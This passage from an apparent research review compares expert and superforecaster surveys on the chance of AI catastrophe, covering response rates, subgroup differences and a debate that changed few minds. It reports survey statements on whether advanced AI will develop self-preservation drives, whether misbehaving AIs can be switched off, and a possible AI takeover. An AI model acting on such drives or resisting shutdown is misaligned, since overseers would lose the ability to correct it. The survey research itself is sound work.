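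For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate substantially.

All respondents were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Some 58% of respondents gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. While 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group still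 gave at least 5% to an extremely bad one.

Each respondent also answered one of three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The share who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 41% for the question about AI advances within the next hundred years to 51% for the one about loss of control over AI. Including the question put to everyone, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

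The median answers to the four questions were 5% or 10%, but the means differed more. Researchers gave extinction or disempowerment a mean of 16.2% when they considered it alone, but gave an extremely bad outcome a mean of only 9% when they had to weigh it against four others. The content of the questions doesn't easily explain the lower figure, since "extremely bad" is the broader category and the question assumes that very powerful AI exists. Researchers probably gave lower answers because they had to leave room for good outcomes.

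The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though the 2023 respondents expected machines to match humans at all tasks thirteen years sooner than the 2022 respondents did. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 researchers from two of the same conferences, in which the median was lower, at 2%.

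### Region, seniority and prior thought

If shared background strongly affected AI researchers' estimates, the survey's subgroups should differ. They differ most clearly by region. On the extinction questions, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. Researchers educated in Asia also expected human-level AI about eleven years earlier than everyone else, which might explain why some of their risk estimates are higher. But on the question everyone was asked, all three groups gave 5% to an extremely bad outcome, so the worry clearly extends beyond the Californian circles where AI safety grew up.

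Seniority made little difference, at least when measured by citations.

| Group | Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| Over 100 citations | 62.3% |
| Over 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| Over 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

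Concern falls slightly with years in the field. Among people with at least 20 years of experience, fewer than half gave an estimate of 5% or more, so their median was just under 5%. They may have seen too many exaggerated promises about AI to believe in its dangers, or people who chose AI decades ago may differ from those who choose it now. The groups overlap, and the gap between the most experienced group and everyone else is only ten percentage points.

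Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject. Grace and colleagues caution that the researchers who had thought more may have better judgement or may have already been worried. Field found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, so the survey's typical respondent may be giving a first impression.

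These differences are small compared with the disagreement among individual researchers. The largest gap between medians is a factor of two, 5% versus 10%. On the general extinction question, at least half of the researchers answered 5% or less, while 47% answered 10% or more.

### Who answered

Non-response bias distorts a survey when the people who answer hold different opinions from those who don't. To check for it, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

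Missing some groups of people changes the result much only if those groups think differently, and the groups compared here mostly don't. Researchers in industry and academia gave the same median estimate. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of either sample. Researchers in Asia were under-represented and tend to give higher estimates, so including more of them would, if anything, have raised the result. The comparison couldn't cover people's opinions or their ties to effective altruism, because university web pages don't list either.

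The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" so that people's opinions would not affect who took part. Announcing the topic in advance can attract a far more worried crowd, like the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

AI Impacts' invitation named some of the organisers and linked to their earlier surveys, so people who followed the subject could have guessed what the survey was about. AI Impacts concedes that safety researchers were probably keener to take part. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Suppose all of them were activists who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About 53% of the other respondents would still have given it that much, so the median without the activists would still be at least 5%.

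Other evidence also suggests that the sample was not full of AI risk campaigners. In 2023, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, which campaigners would be unlikely to believe. In an informal trial in 2022, invitations with different logos, including MIRI's, got similar response rates.

### The critics

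Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects objections from several researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He also objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, because he argued that almost any result could then support an alarming conclusion. His objection to that assumption applies to the question about five outcomes. The three extinction questions don't require it, and their medians were no lower.

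Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. One of the three questions, which had the highest median answer at 10%, does name human inability to control AI as the cause, but it doesn't describe a sequence of events that anyone could check. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done any careful analysis. AI Impacts agrees that the estimates are rough and defends them mainly as evidence against the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, which they can be without being accurate forecasts.

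Other critics pointed to the survey's effective altruist funders, including Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' research, told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces arguing against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct. AI Impacts also says it has little reason to please anyone because it has found this kind of work easy to fund. Neither reply rules out that the funders influenced which questions seemed worth asking. But half of the respondents had to consider everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction.

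Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that busy senior people ignore such emails, as she had. She was right, but the highly cited researchers who did answer gave much the same estimates as everyone else. She also pointed out that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. AI Impacts can't correct for this statistically, because even a 100% response rate would not have included people outside the sampling frame.

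The questions in the AI Impacts survey combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so nobody knows how much of the 5% is for extinction itself. AI Impacts points out this weakness, which its critics mostly missed. Some respondents wrote comments about other disasters, and AI Impacts suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the 5%. Headlines about a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity therefore overstate the survey's result.

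### How wrong could the silent majority make it?

About 85% of the researchers contacted did not respond, so without assumptions about their views, the survey supports only very loose conclusions about the whole group. Among those who did respond, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If every nonrespondent would have answered below 5%, the share among everyone contacted would be about 9% (0.15 × 0.58). If every nonrespondent would have answered 5% or more, it would be about 94% (0.15 × 0.58 + 0.85).

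The gap between these worst-case bounds is always 1 − *r*, here 85 percentage points. Inviting ten times as many people wouldn't narrow it if only 15% of them replied. The median has no useful bounds, because when fewer than half of a group answer, the missing answers could in principle put it anywhere from 0% to 100%. Nearly every large survey of scientists has this problem. AI Impacts cites a 2025 survey of AI researchers with a response rate of 4%.

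Neither extreme is believable, since each requires more than 15,000 nonrespondents to be on the same side of the question. The bounds are wide because they allow for any behaviour, and evidence about how people behaved can narrow them.

Of the 3,270 people who opened the questionnaire, 492 left without answering anything. If all 492 left because of their opinions, as Dietterich apparently did, the share giving at least 5% among everyone who opened it would be between about 49% and 64%. Of those who did respond, 95% finished. So people who disliked the questions can't have distorted the result very much, and any large bias must come from the roughly 15,200 people who never opened the questionnaire. Most of them knew little about the survey beyond what was in a vague email.

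For the true median to fall below 5%, researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more would need to have been about 1.4 times as likely to respond to the survey as everyone else. Response rates of roughly 17% and 13% would be enough, a modest difference that is smaller than the one between industry and academia. AI Impacts argues convincingly against massive bias, but mild bias could still have raised the median from, say, 3% to 5%.

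The broader finding that many AI researchers see a real risk is much more reliable. If only a quarter of everyone contacted held that view, about 35% of them would have had to respond, compared with about 8% of the rest. A gap that large is hard to explain, because the invitation didn't mention risk. It would also make it odd that researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median as the whole sample on the extinction questions.

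In 2024 AI Impacts also sent non-respondents a link for explaining why they had declined, and only twelve replied. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected the research to have, such as support for slowing AI. AI Impacts mentions that reasons like this could account for about 10% of non-respondents, though it considers that unlikely. If they did, and if all of those people would have answered below 5% while the other non-respondents think as the respondents do, the share giving at least 5% would drop from 58% to 53%. If the proportion with such reasons were two in twelve, the share would drop to just under 50% and the median would slip below 5%, but twelve replies are far too few to tell which proportion is closer.

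Researchers could get better evidence by pursuing a small random group of non-respondents until most of them answered. AI Impacts has suggested paying some people much more than $50. If 80% of such a group replied and 58% of those gave at least 5%, the worst-case bounds for the whole group would be about 46% and 66%. Researchers would then learn more about the majority who didn't respond from a few hundred well-paid replies than from several thousand more at the usual rate.

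## Whether profession, region or affiliation predicts the estimate

The AI Impacts survey covered only people who publish AI research, so it can't show whether economists, policy analysts or company staff would answer differently. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits people from all of these groups for its LEAP panel and asks everyone the same questions.

### Who is on the panel

The Institute has surveyed LEAP's members about once a month since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain how they built the panel and report its first three waves of forecasts. They wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. They found computer scientists through citation counts and top-rated conference papers, and economists mainly through their work on AI and technology.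 They also chose company staff who had helped build leading models or worked for heavily funded AI firms, and policy experts from influential research institutes.

| Group | Experts | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| AI company staff | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
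| Policy experts | 119 | 75 work for just 17 organisations, such as RAND and Brookings |

These 339 experts each completed at least one of the first three waves, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. About 78% of the experts were men and 67% lived in North America.

Joining LEAP takes more commitment than answering a single questionnaire. Experts earn about $167 per survey and spend a median of 44 minutes on it. They can win prizes for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasters most when they report what they believe. Only 280 of the 4,013 people on the Institute's lists (about 7%) took part, and recommendations from invitees helped bring the total to 339. The participation rate was 11% for policy experts and 3.5% for people in industry.

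The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track how their views change. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first repeat, in which participants again forecast AI's impact on society by 2040.

### Small differences between professions

In the first three waves the Institute asked how fast AI would improve and spread, not whether it would cause a catastrophe. For example, members forecast how much electricity AI would use and what share of American working hours would involve generative AI.

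Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of professions on every forecast where a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. If the professions held identical views, about 20 would be significant by chance. The tests overlap because the same people gave forecasts for several dates and each profession appears in half of the comparisons, so the 12 extra results are weak evidence of real differences. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the professions largely expect similar futures, contrary to the popular idea that economists doubt AI progress while company employees are optimistic about it.

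Comparisons between groups this small could still miss modest differences. LEAP's experts generally expected slightly faster progress than its superforecasters. In a random pairing of one from each group, the expert would expect faster progress about 55% of the time, counting ties as half. By a rough calculation, a difference that size between two professions with 76 members each would reach statistical significance less than a quarter of the time. The figure would have to be about 63% for the difference to be detected reliably.

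Disagreement among individual experts was much larger. A quarter thought generative AI would assist with at most 9% of American working hours in 2030, and another quarter thought at least 30%. They were just as divided over whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter put the chance below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%.

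The professions may agree partly because they overlap. The Institute assigned members to a profession by their current employer, so it counted some members who had entered through the lists of academic authors as company staff. Among members with citation data, the median is 9,100 citations for company staff and 7,100 for computer scientists. The two groups have probably read many of the same papers.

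Members of one profession can also hold opposing views that cancel out in an average. LEAP's policy experts include staff of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risk, and of AI Now, which focuses on the harm AI companies do today. The average of two such people's estimates could easily match the average economist's estimate.

On one question the panel will also judge its own forecasts. Members predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and their average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It changed the wording after readers of *Introducing LEAP*, its 2025 summary of the results, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Homogeneity is also a problem here, because a blind spot shared by the members would affect both their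 forecasts and the 2030 vote used to score them.

### Reweighting by affiliation and region

People tied to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts on the Institute's original list but 28% of those who responded, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else. The Institute defines these ties broadly to include past funding of a person or their employer, public support for the movement, and any work focused on AI safety or catastrophic risk. An AI safety researcher who dislikes effective altruism would still count.

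Murphy and colleagues corrected the imbalance by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Raking adjusts the respondents' weights so that the sample matches its target on one trait, then on the next, and repeats the cycle until every trait matches closely.

| | Original list | Respondents | Respondents after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Work for a leading AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
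| Live in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Men | 77% | 78% | 78% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |

Reweighting hardly changed the experts' forecasts. The typical shift in the median was zero in all three waves, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the answers were). So the surplus of people with ties to effective altruism had little effect on LEAP's overall forecasts of AI progress.

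These people may still think differently from everyone else. Suppose the typical expert with such ties gave a higher answer than three quarters of the experts without them, which would be a large difference. If both groups' answers followed a bell curve, cutting the first group's weight from 28% to 12% would lower the overall median by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Forecasters also like round numbers, so a median of exactly 20% can stay the same even after substantial reweighting.

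The adjustments may also have offset one another. Reweighting halved the influence of people tied to effective altruism and doubled that of people at leading AI labs. If both groups expect faster progress than other experts do, the two changes would push the median in opposite directions. Comparing members with and without these ties directly would be much more informative than the reweighted median.

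LEAP is less useful for comparing regions. Only about a third of the experts live outside North America, and they are spread across several continents and four professions. Reweighting can't make the panel globally representative, because 60% of the people on the original list lived in North America. The AI Impacts survey is still better evidence on region. In that survey, researchers educated in Asia gave higher estimates than others on the extinction questions but not on the question about extremely bad outcomes.

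### What the panel expects of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts about AI catastrophe in the panel's ninth survey wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The table combines two of the Institute's summaries of the experts' median probabilities.

| Assumed AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
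| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median estimate is about twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2030, and about five times as high for the later dates. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could grow so large, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

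The experts also put the chance of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause at 10% by 2100. The median expert attributes about two thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

Both Forecasting Research Institute summaries treat the experts as one group, so the medians don't show whether economists and policy staff differ as little about catastrophe as they do about progress, or whether people tied to effective altruism give higher estimates. The panel's membership may also have changed, since 23% fewer experts completed the second wave of the survey than the first. If worried members are more likely to stay, the median can rise without anyone changing their mind.

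In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a far lower probability of extinction from AI than the experts did, but they later gave a higher probability of a much smaller disaster. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, while the experts gave 62% and the public 35%.

Superforecasters therefore don't play down every danger from AI. LEAP's forecasters mostly expected the smaller disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Infrastructure failures and cyberattacks have happened many times, so a forecaster can start from comparable past cases. Extinction has no such record, so people who rely on past cases will tend to give it a low probability. If that explains the pattern, the effect of superforecasters' background on their estimates depends on how unprecedented the event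 is.

### Disagreement about pace and disagreement about effects

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement about how fast AI will improve and about what it will do at a given rate of improvement. It surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5%, and differences between groups were small relative to the disagreement within them.

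Statisticians compare these two sources of disagreement by splitting the variance, the average squared distance of the answers from their mean:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the groups' means

Suppose half of the economists answer 1% and half 9%, while half of an equally large group of policy staff answer 3% and half 11%. The groups' means are 5% and 7%. The variance within each group is 16, the variance between the means is 1, and the total is 17. Profession would then account for 1/17 of the variance, or about 6%, so knowing someone's profession would hardly help you guess their answer.

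Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to separate disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about how capable AI would affect the economy. Each respondent gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and an economic forecast for each scenario. If a respondent's answers are consistent, their overall forecast equals the average of their scenario forecasts, weighted by the probabilities they gave.

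In an invented example, an economist gives rapid progress a 50% chance and expects growth of 3% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't, so her overall forecast is 2.5%. A colleague who agrees about the effects but gives rapid progress only a 25% chance would forecast 2.25%. Another who agrees about the odds but expects 6% growth under rapid progress would forecast 4%. In this example, the disagreement about effects changes the forecast far more than the disagreement about pace.

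Karger and colleagues found the same pattern in the real answers. Experts disagreed about the economy's long-run future mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do. Economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, but their forecasts for the rapid scenario varied much more.

If forecasts of catastrophe follow this pattern, LEAP's first three waves compared the professions on the less divisive part of the problem. A comparison with AI risk specialists suggests that the forecasts may follow it. Guests at the 2026 summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. LEAP's median for a catastrophe by 2100 is 10%, even when its experts assume rapid progress. Some of the gap must come from the summit's question, which included disempowerment without mass death. But different views on the pace of AI can't easily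 explain the rest, so the two groups probably disagree about how dangerous very capable AI would be.

The economic study sampled economists more widely than LEAP did, including faculty from the top 100 economics departments, so its results depend less on economists who already follow AI. The two projects share several authors and a funder, Coefficient Giving, so the study is not fully independent confirmation.

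### Whether unfamiliarity causes scepticism

Beliefs about what AI systems are might predict estimates better than profession does. Field asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

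These clusters are tendencies rather than opposing camps. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, so one may account for as little as 6% of the variation in the other. The survey also found that 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

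Safety researchers stood apart from the other two professions, which gave similar answers.

| Statement (average agreement, 1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce it | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
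| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

("Human-level AI" here stands for Field's stricter definition, AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.)

Probably only seven safety researchers rated the statements, since Field's percentages imply at most ten and all nine of the group's averages are multiples of one seventh. Even with seven people, chance alone would rarely produce gaps as large as those on the off switch. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, which is a larger problem than their small number.

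Field attributes the scepticism to many experts' unfamiliarity with the safety literature. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, as had 70% of the academics. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always just turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

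The answers about self-preservation fit this explanation badly. Instrumental convergence is the standard argument that AI systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, so experts who don't know the argument should be much less likely to expect that drive. Yet 51% of all respondents expected it, and academics agreed almost as strongly as safety researchers. The two groups differed far more on whether people could switch off a dangerous system.

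The causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to learn the field's vocabulary. And because only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, the survey could show a link between knowledge and worry that doesn't exist among AI experts in general. Suppose he had emailed 1,000 people, half of them informed about AI safety and half not, and that half of each group were worried. If 20% of the informed, worried people and 8% of everyone else replied, he would have received 110 answers. Among those who replied, 71% of the informed would be worried but only 50% of the uninformed, a correlation of about 0.21. Field's correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only slightly stronger, at 0.23.

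Field's reading experiment could have separated cause from effect, but only 87 people continued past the reading. That left about 22 for each of the four passages, too few to detect anything but a large change of opinion.

Answers to LEAP's question about smaller disasters give the theory mixed support. The public, who presumably know least about AI, gave the lowest estimate. But superforecasters, whom the Institute chose for their forecasting record and not for knowledge of AI, gave the highest. They spent a median of 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about twice as long as the experts, so general diligence may matter as well as familiarity with the safety literature.

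### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie gave a different account of how distance from research affects belief. He argued that people who are committed to a technology but don't do the research, such as managers and users, are often the most certain about it, because they see the results without the difficulties. The researchers are less certain because they know the weak points in the evidence they produce. People who distrust the institutions behind the technology, or who favour a rival one, also have serious doubts. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research dips in the middle.

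In Field's account, knowing more about AI safety makes people more worried, while in MacKenzie's, doing research makes people less certain of what their own community believes, whether it believes AI is dangerous or under control. For example, an AI company's engineers might doubt its safety measures more than its executives do, and a researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour might be less sure of disaster than a campaigner or a new recruit who has read the field's best-known essays. MacKenzie's idea suggests that the most confident estimates in either community will often come from people one step away from the research, though it can't show which community is right.

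MacKenzie's pattern is hard to check against Field's safety researchers. Their average response to the statement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI was 1.29, so if seven people answered, five or six of them must have strongly disagreed. That looks like certainty at the centre of the field, contrary to the pattern. But if the fellows among them were newcomers, they may belong in MacKenzie's low-uncertainty trough. Field's industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, as the theory would predict if industry staff apply AI research more than they produce it. There were only about 14 of them, though, so the difference means little.

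LEAP collects better data for this purpose. On many questions, members give a central forecast and two other values, one they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below and one they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. Murphy and colleagues plan to report the width of individual members' ranges. If MacKenzie's pattern holds for AI, members who run experiments on AI systems should give wider ranges than those who manage, fund or promote such work.

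## Why superforecasters and AI risk experts did not converge after months of debate

Surveys like LEAP's can measure how much groups disagree, but not whether discussion would reduce the disagreement. If superforecasters and AI risk experts disagree because each group knows things the other doesn't, months of discussion should bring their estimates closer. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice, in a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller, more intensive project in 2023.

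### The 2022 tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term indicators are hard to find. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, rewarded participants for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

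The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (One of the Institute's summaries swaps the two figures.) The organisers approached existential risk organisations, university departments and company research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. One call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. The first step in applying was to answer questions about one's views on existential risk. The organisers chose the 80 experts from hundreds of applicants: 32 on AI, 15 on existential risk in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and nine on climate.

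*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the format of the tournament whose results it uses. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated again before submitting new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which had 59 questions.

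The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so for dates after 2030 they rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts and gave prizes for good written explanations. The table shows the median forecasts for AI, from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the Institute. Extinction here means a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median as a multiple |
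|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The ratio between the two groups' estimates was largest for the near future, when both thought disaster very unlikely. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Despite the superforecasters' low probabilities, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks.

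Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some participants blamed the format. One recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous users and waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time memory of the original reasoning had faded. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left fewer people to argue the experts' case.

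Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants may not have influenced one another because they were looking for support for what they already believed, especially since no outcome could embarrass them for decades. If they had been carefully weighing uncertain clues, four months of discussion should have changed their views. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

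The first of these findings also has an innocent explanation. Someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2050s should give a low probability of disaster by 2030 and a high one by 2100. The overestimates are harder to excuse, and we would expect them from people who mostly discuss AI with others who share their fears.

### AI knowledge, outlook or recruitment

Knowing more about AI may not explain why the AI experts were more worried than the superforecasters, because experts on other subjects were more worried too. Experts in fields such as nuclear weapons and biology gave a median probability of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100, closer to the AI experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%. The general existential risk experts gave 4.75%. The 95% interval around the AI experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%, so the tournament can't reliably rank the expert groups, but even the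 bottom of that interval is above the superforecasters' median.

According to the Institute, participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. The Institute found that experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, but it measured the gaps in percentage points, which makes any disagreement about small probabilities look small. As ratios, the gaps were nearly the same. A reader of the Institute's announcement pointed out that nuclear experts put extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Knowledge of AI can't explain a disagreement about nuclear war, so some people seem to be more pessimistic in general.

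Recruitment could produce the same pattern. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. A pandemic specialist in the effective altruism or existential risk communities will hear the case for AI risk from colleagues.

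If the 34 or so experts who had been to a meetup gave the 34 highest estimates, the median of all 80 experts would exceed the estimates of 40 of the other 46. Real estimates wouldn't divide this neatly, and attending one meetup is weak evidence of belonging to a movement. But the tournament's expert medians could still be well above what experts outside the movement believed.

Results from the LEAP panel also suggest that recruitment affects estimates. The Institute recruited the panel's experts mostly through their publications and employers. In 2026 they gave a median probability of 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% from the tournament's AI experts for the same event. The LEAP experts had also seen four more years of news, so recruitment may explain only part of the difference.

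However, the experts were not just repeating the effective altruism movement's best-known numbers. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a 2020 book widely read in the movement, put the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over about a century. The nuclear experts' estimate was more than five times as high, even though it covered only extinction, a narrower event.

Technical knowledge of AI is the weakest of the three explanations, but familiarity with the arguments about AI risk may explain more. In Field's survey, people who were more familiar with AI safety tended to be more concerned, and a pandemic researcher at an existential risk institute may know that literature better than a machine learning professor. Outlook and recruitment are harder to separate from each other because the field attracts people who are already worried.

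### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for AI risk. One participant had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The Institute responded with an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results, and *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

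The Institute chose 22 people because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the Institute expected to give a probability above 10%, and whom staff at the project's funder, Coefficient Giving, had recommended or approved. This sample can help explain why the disagreement lasts, but not how common either view is.

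Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous would not count.

During April and May 2023 the two groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with an opponent, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators from the Institute joined most of the calls and stepped in on the forum when exchanges became combative. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned participants.

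| Probability of existential catastrophe | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The sceptics' estimates barely changed overall, as five sceptics raised theirs, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error. At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group.

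The debate itself seems to have changed few minds. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six credited the political and public response to AI after the release of GPT-4 that March, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose. One had come to think that an AI takeover was more likely than a catastrophe as the project defined it, and one gave no reason.

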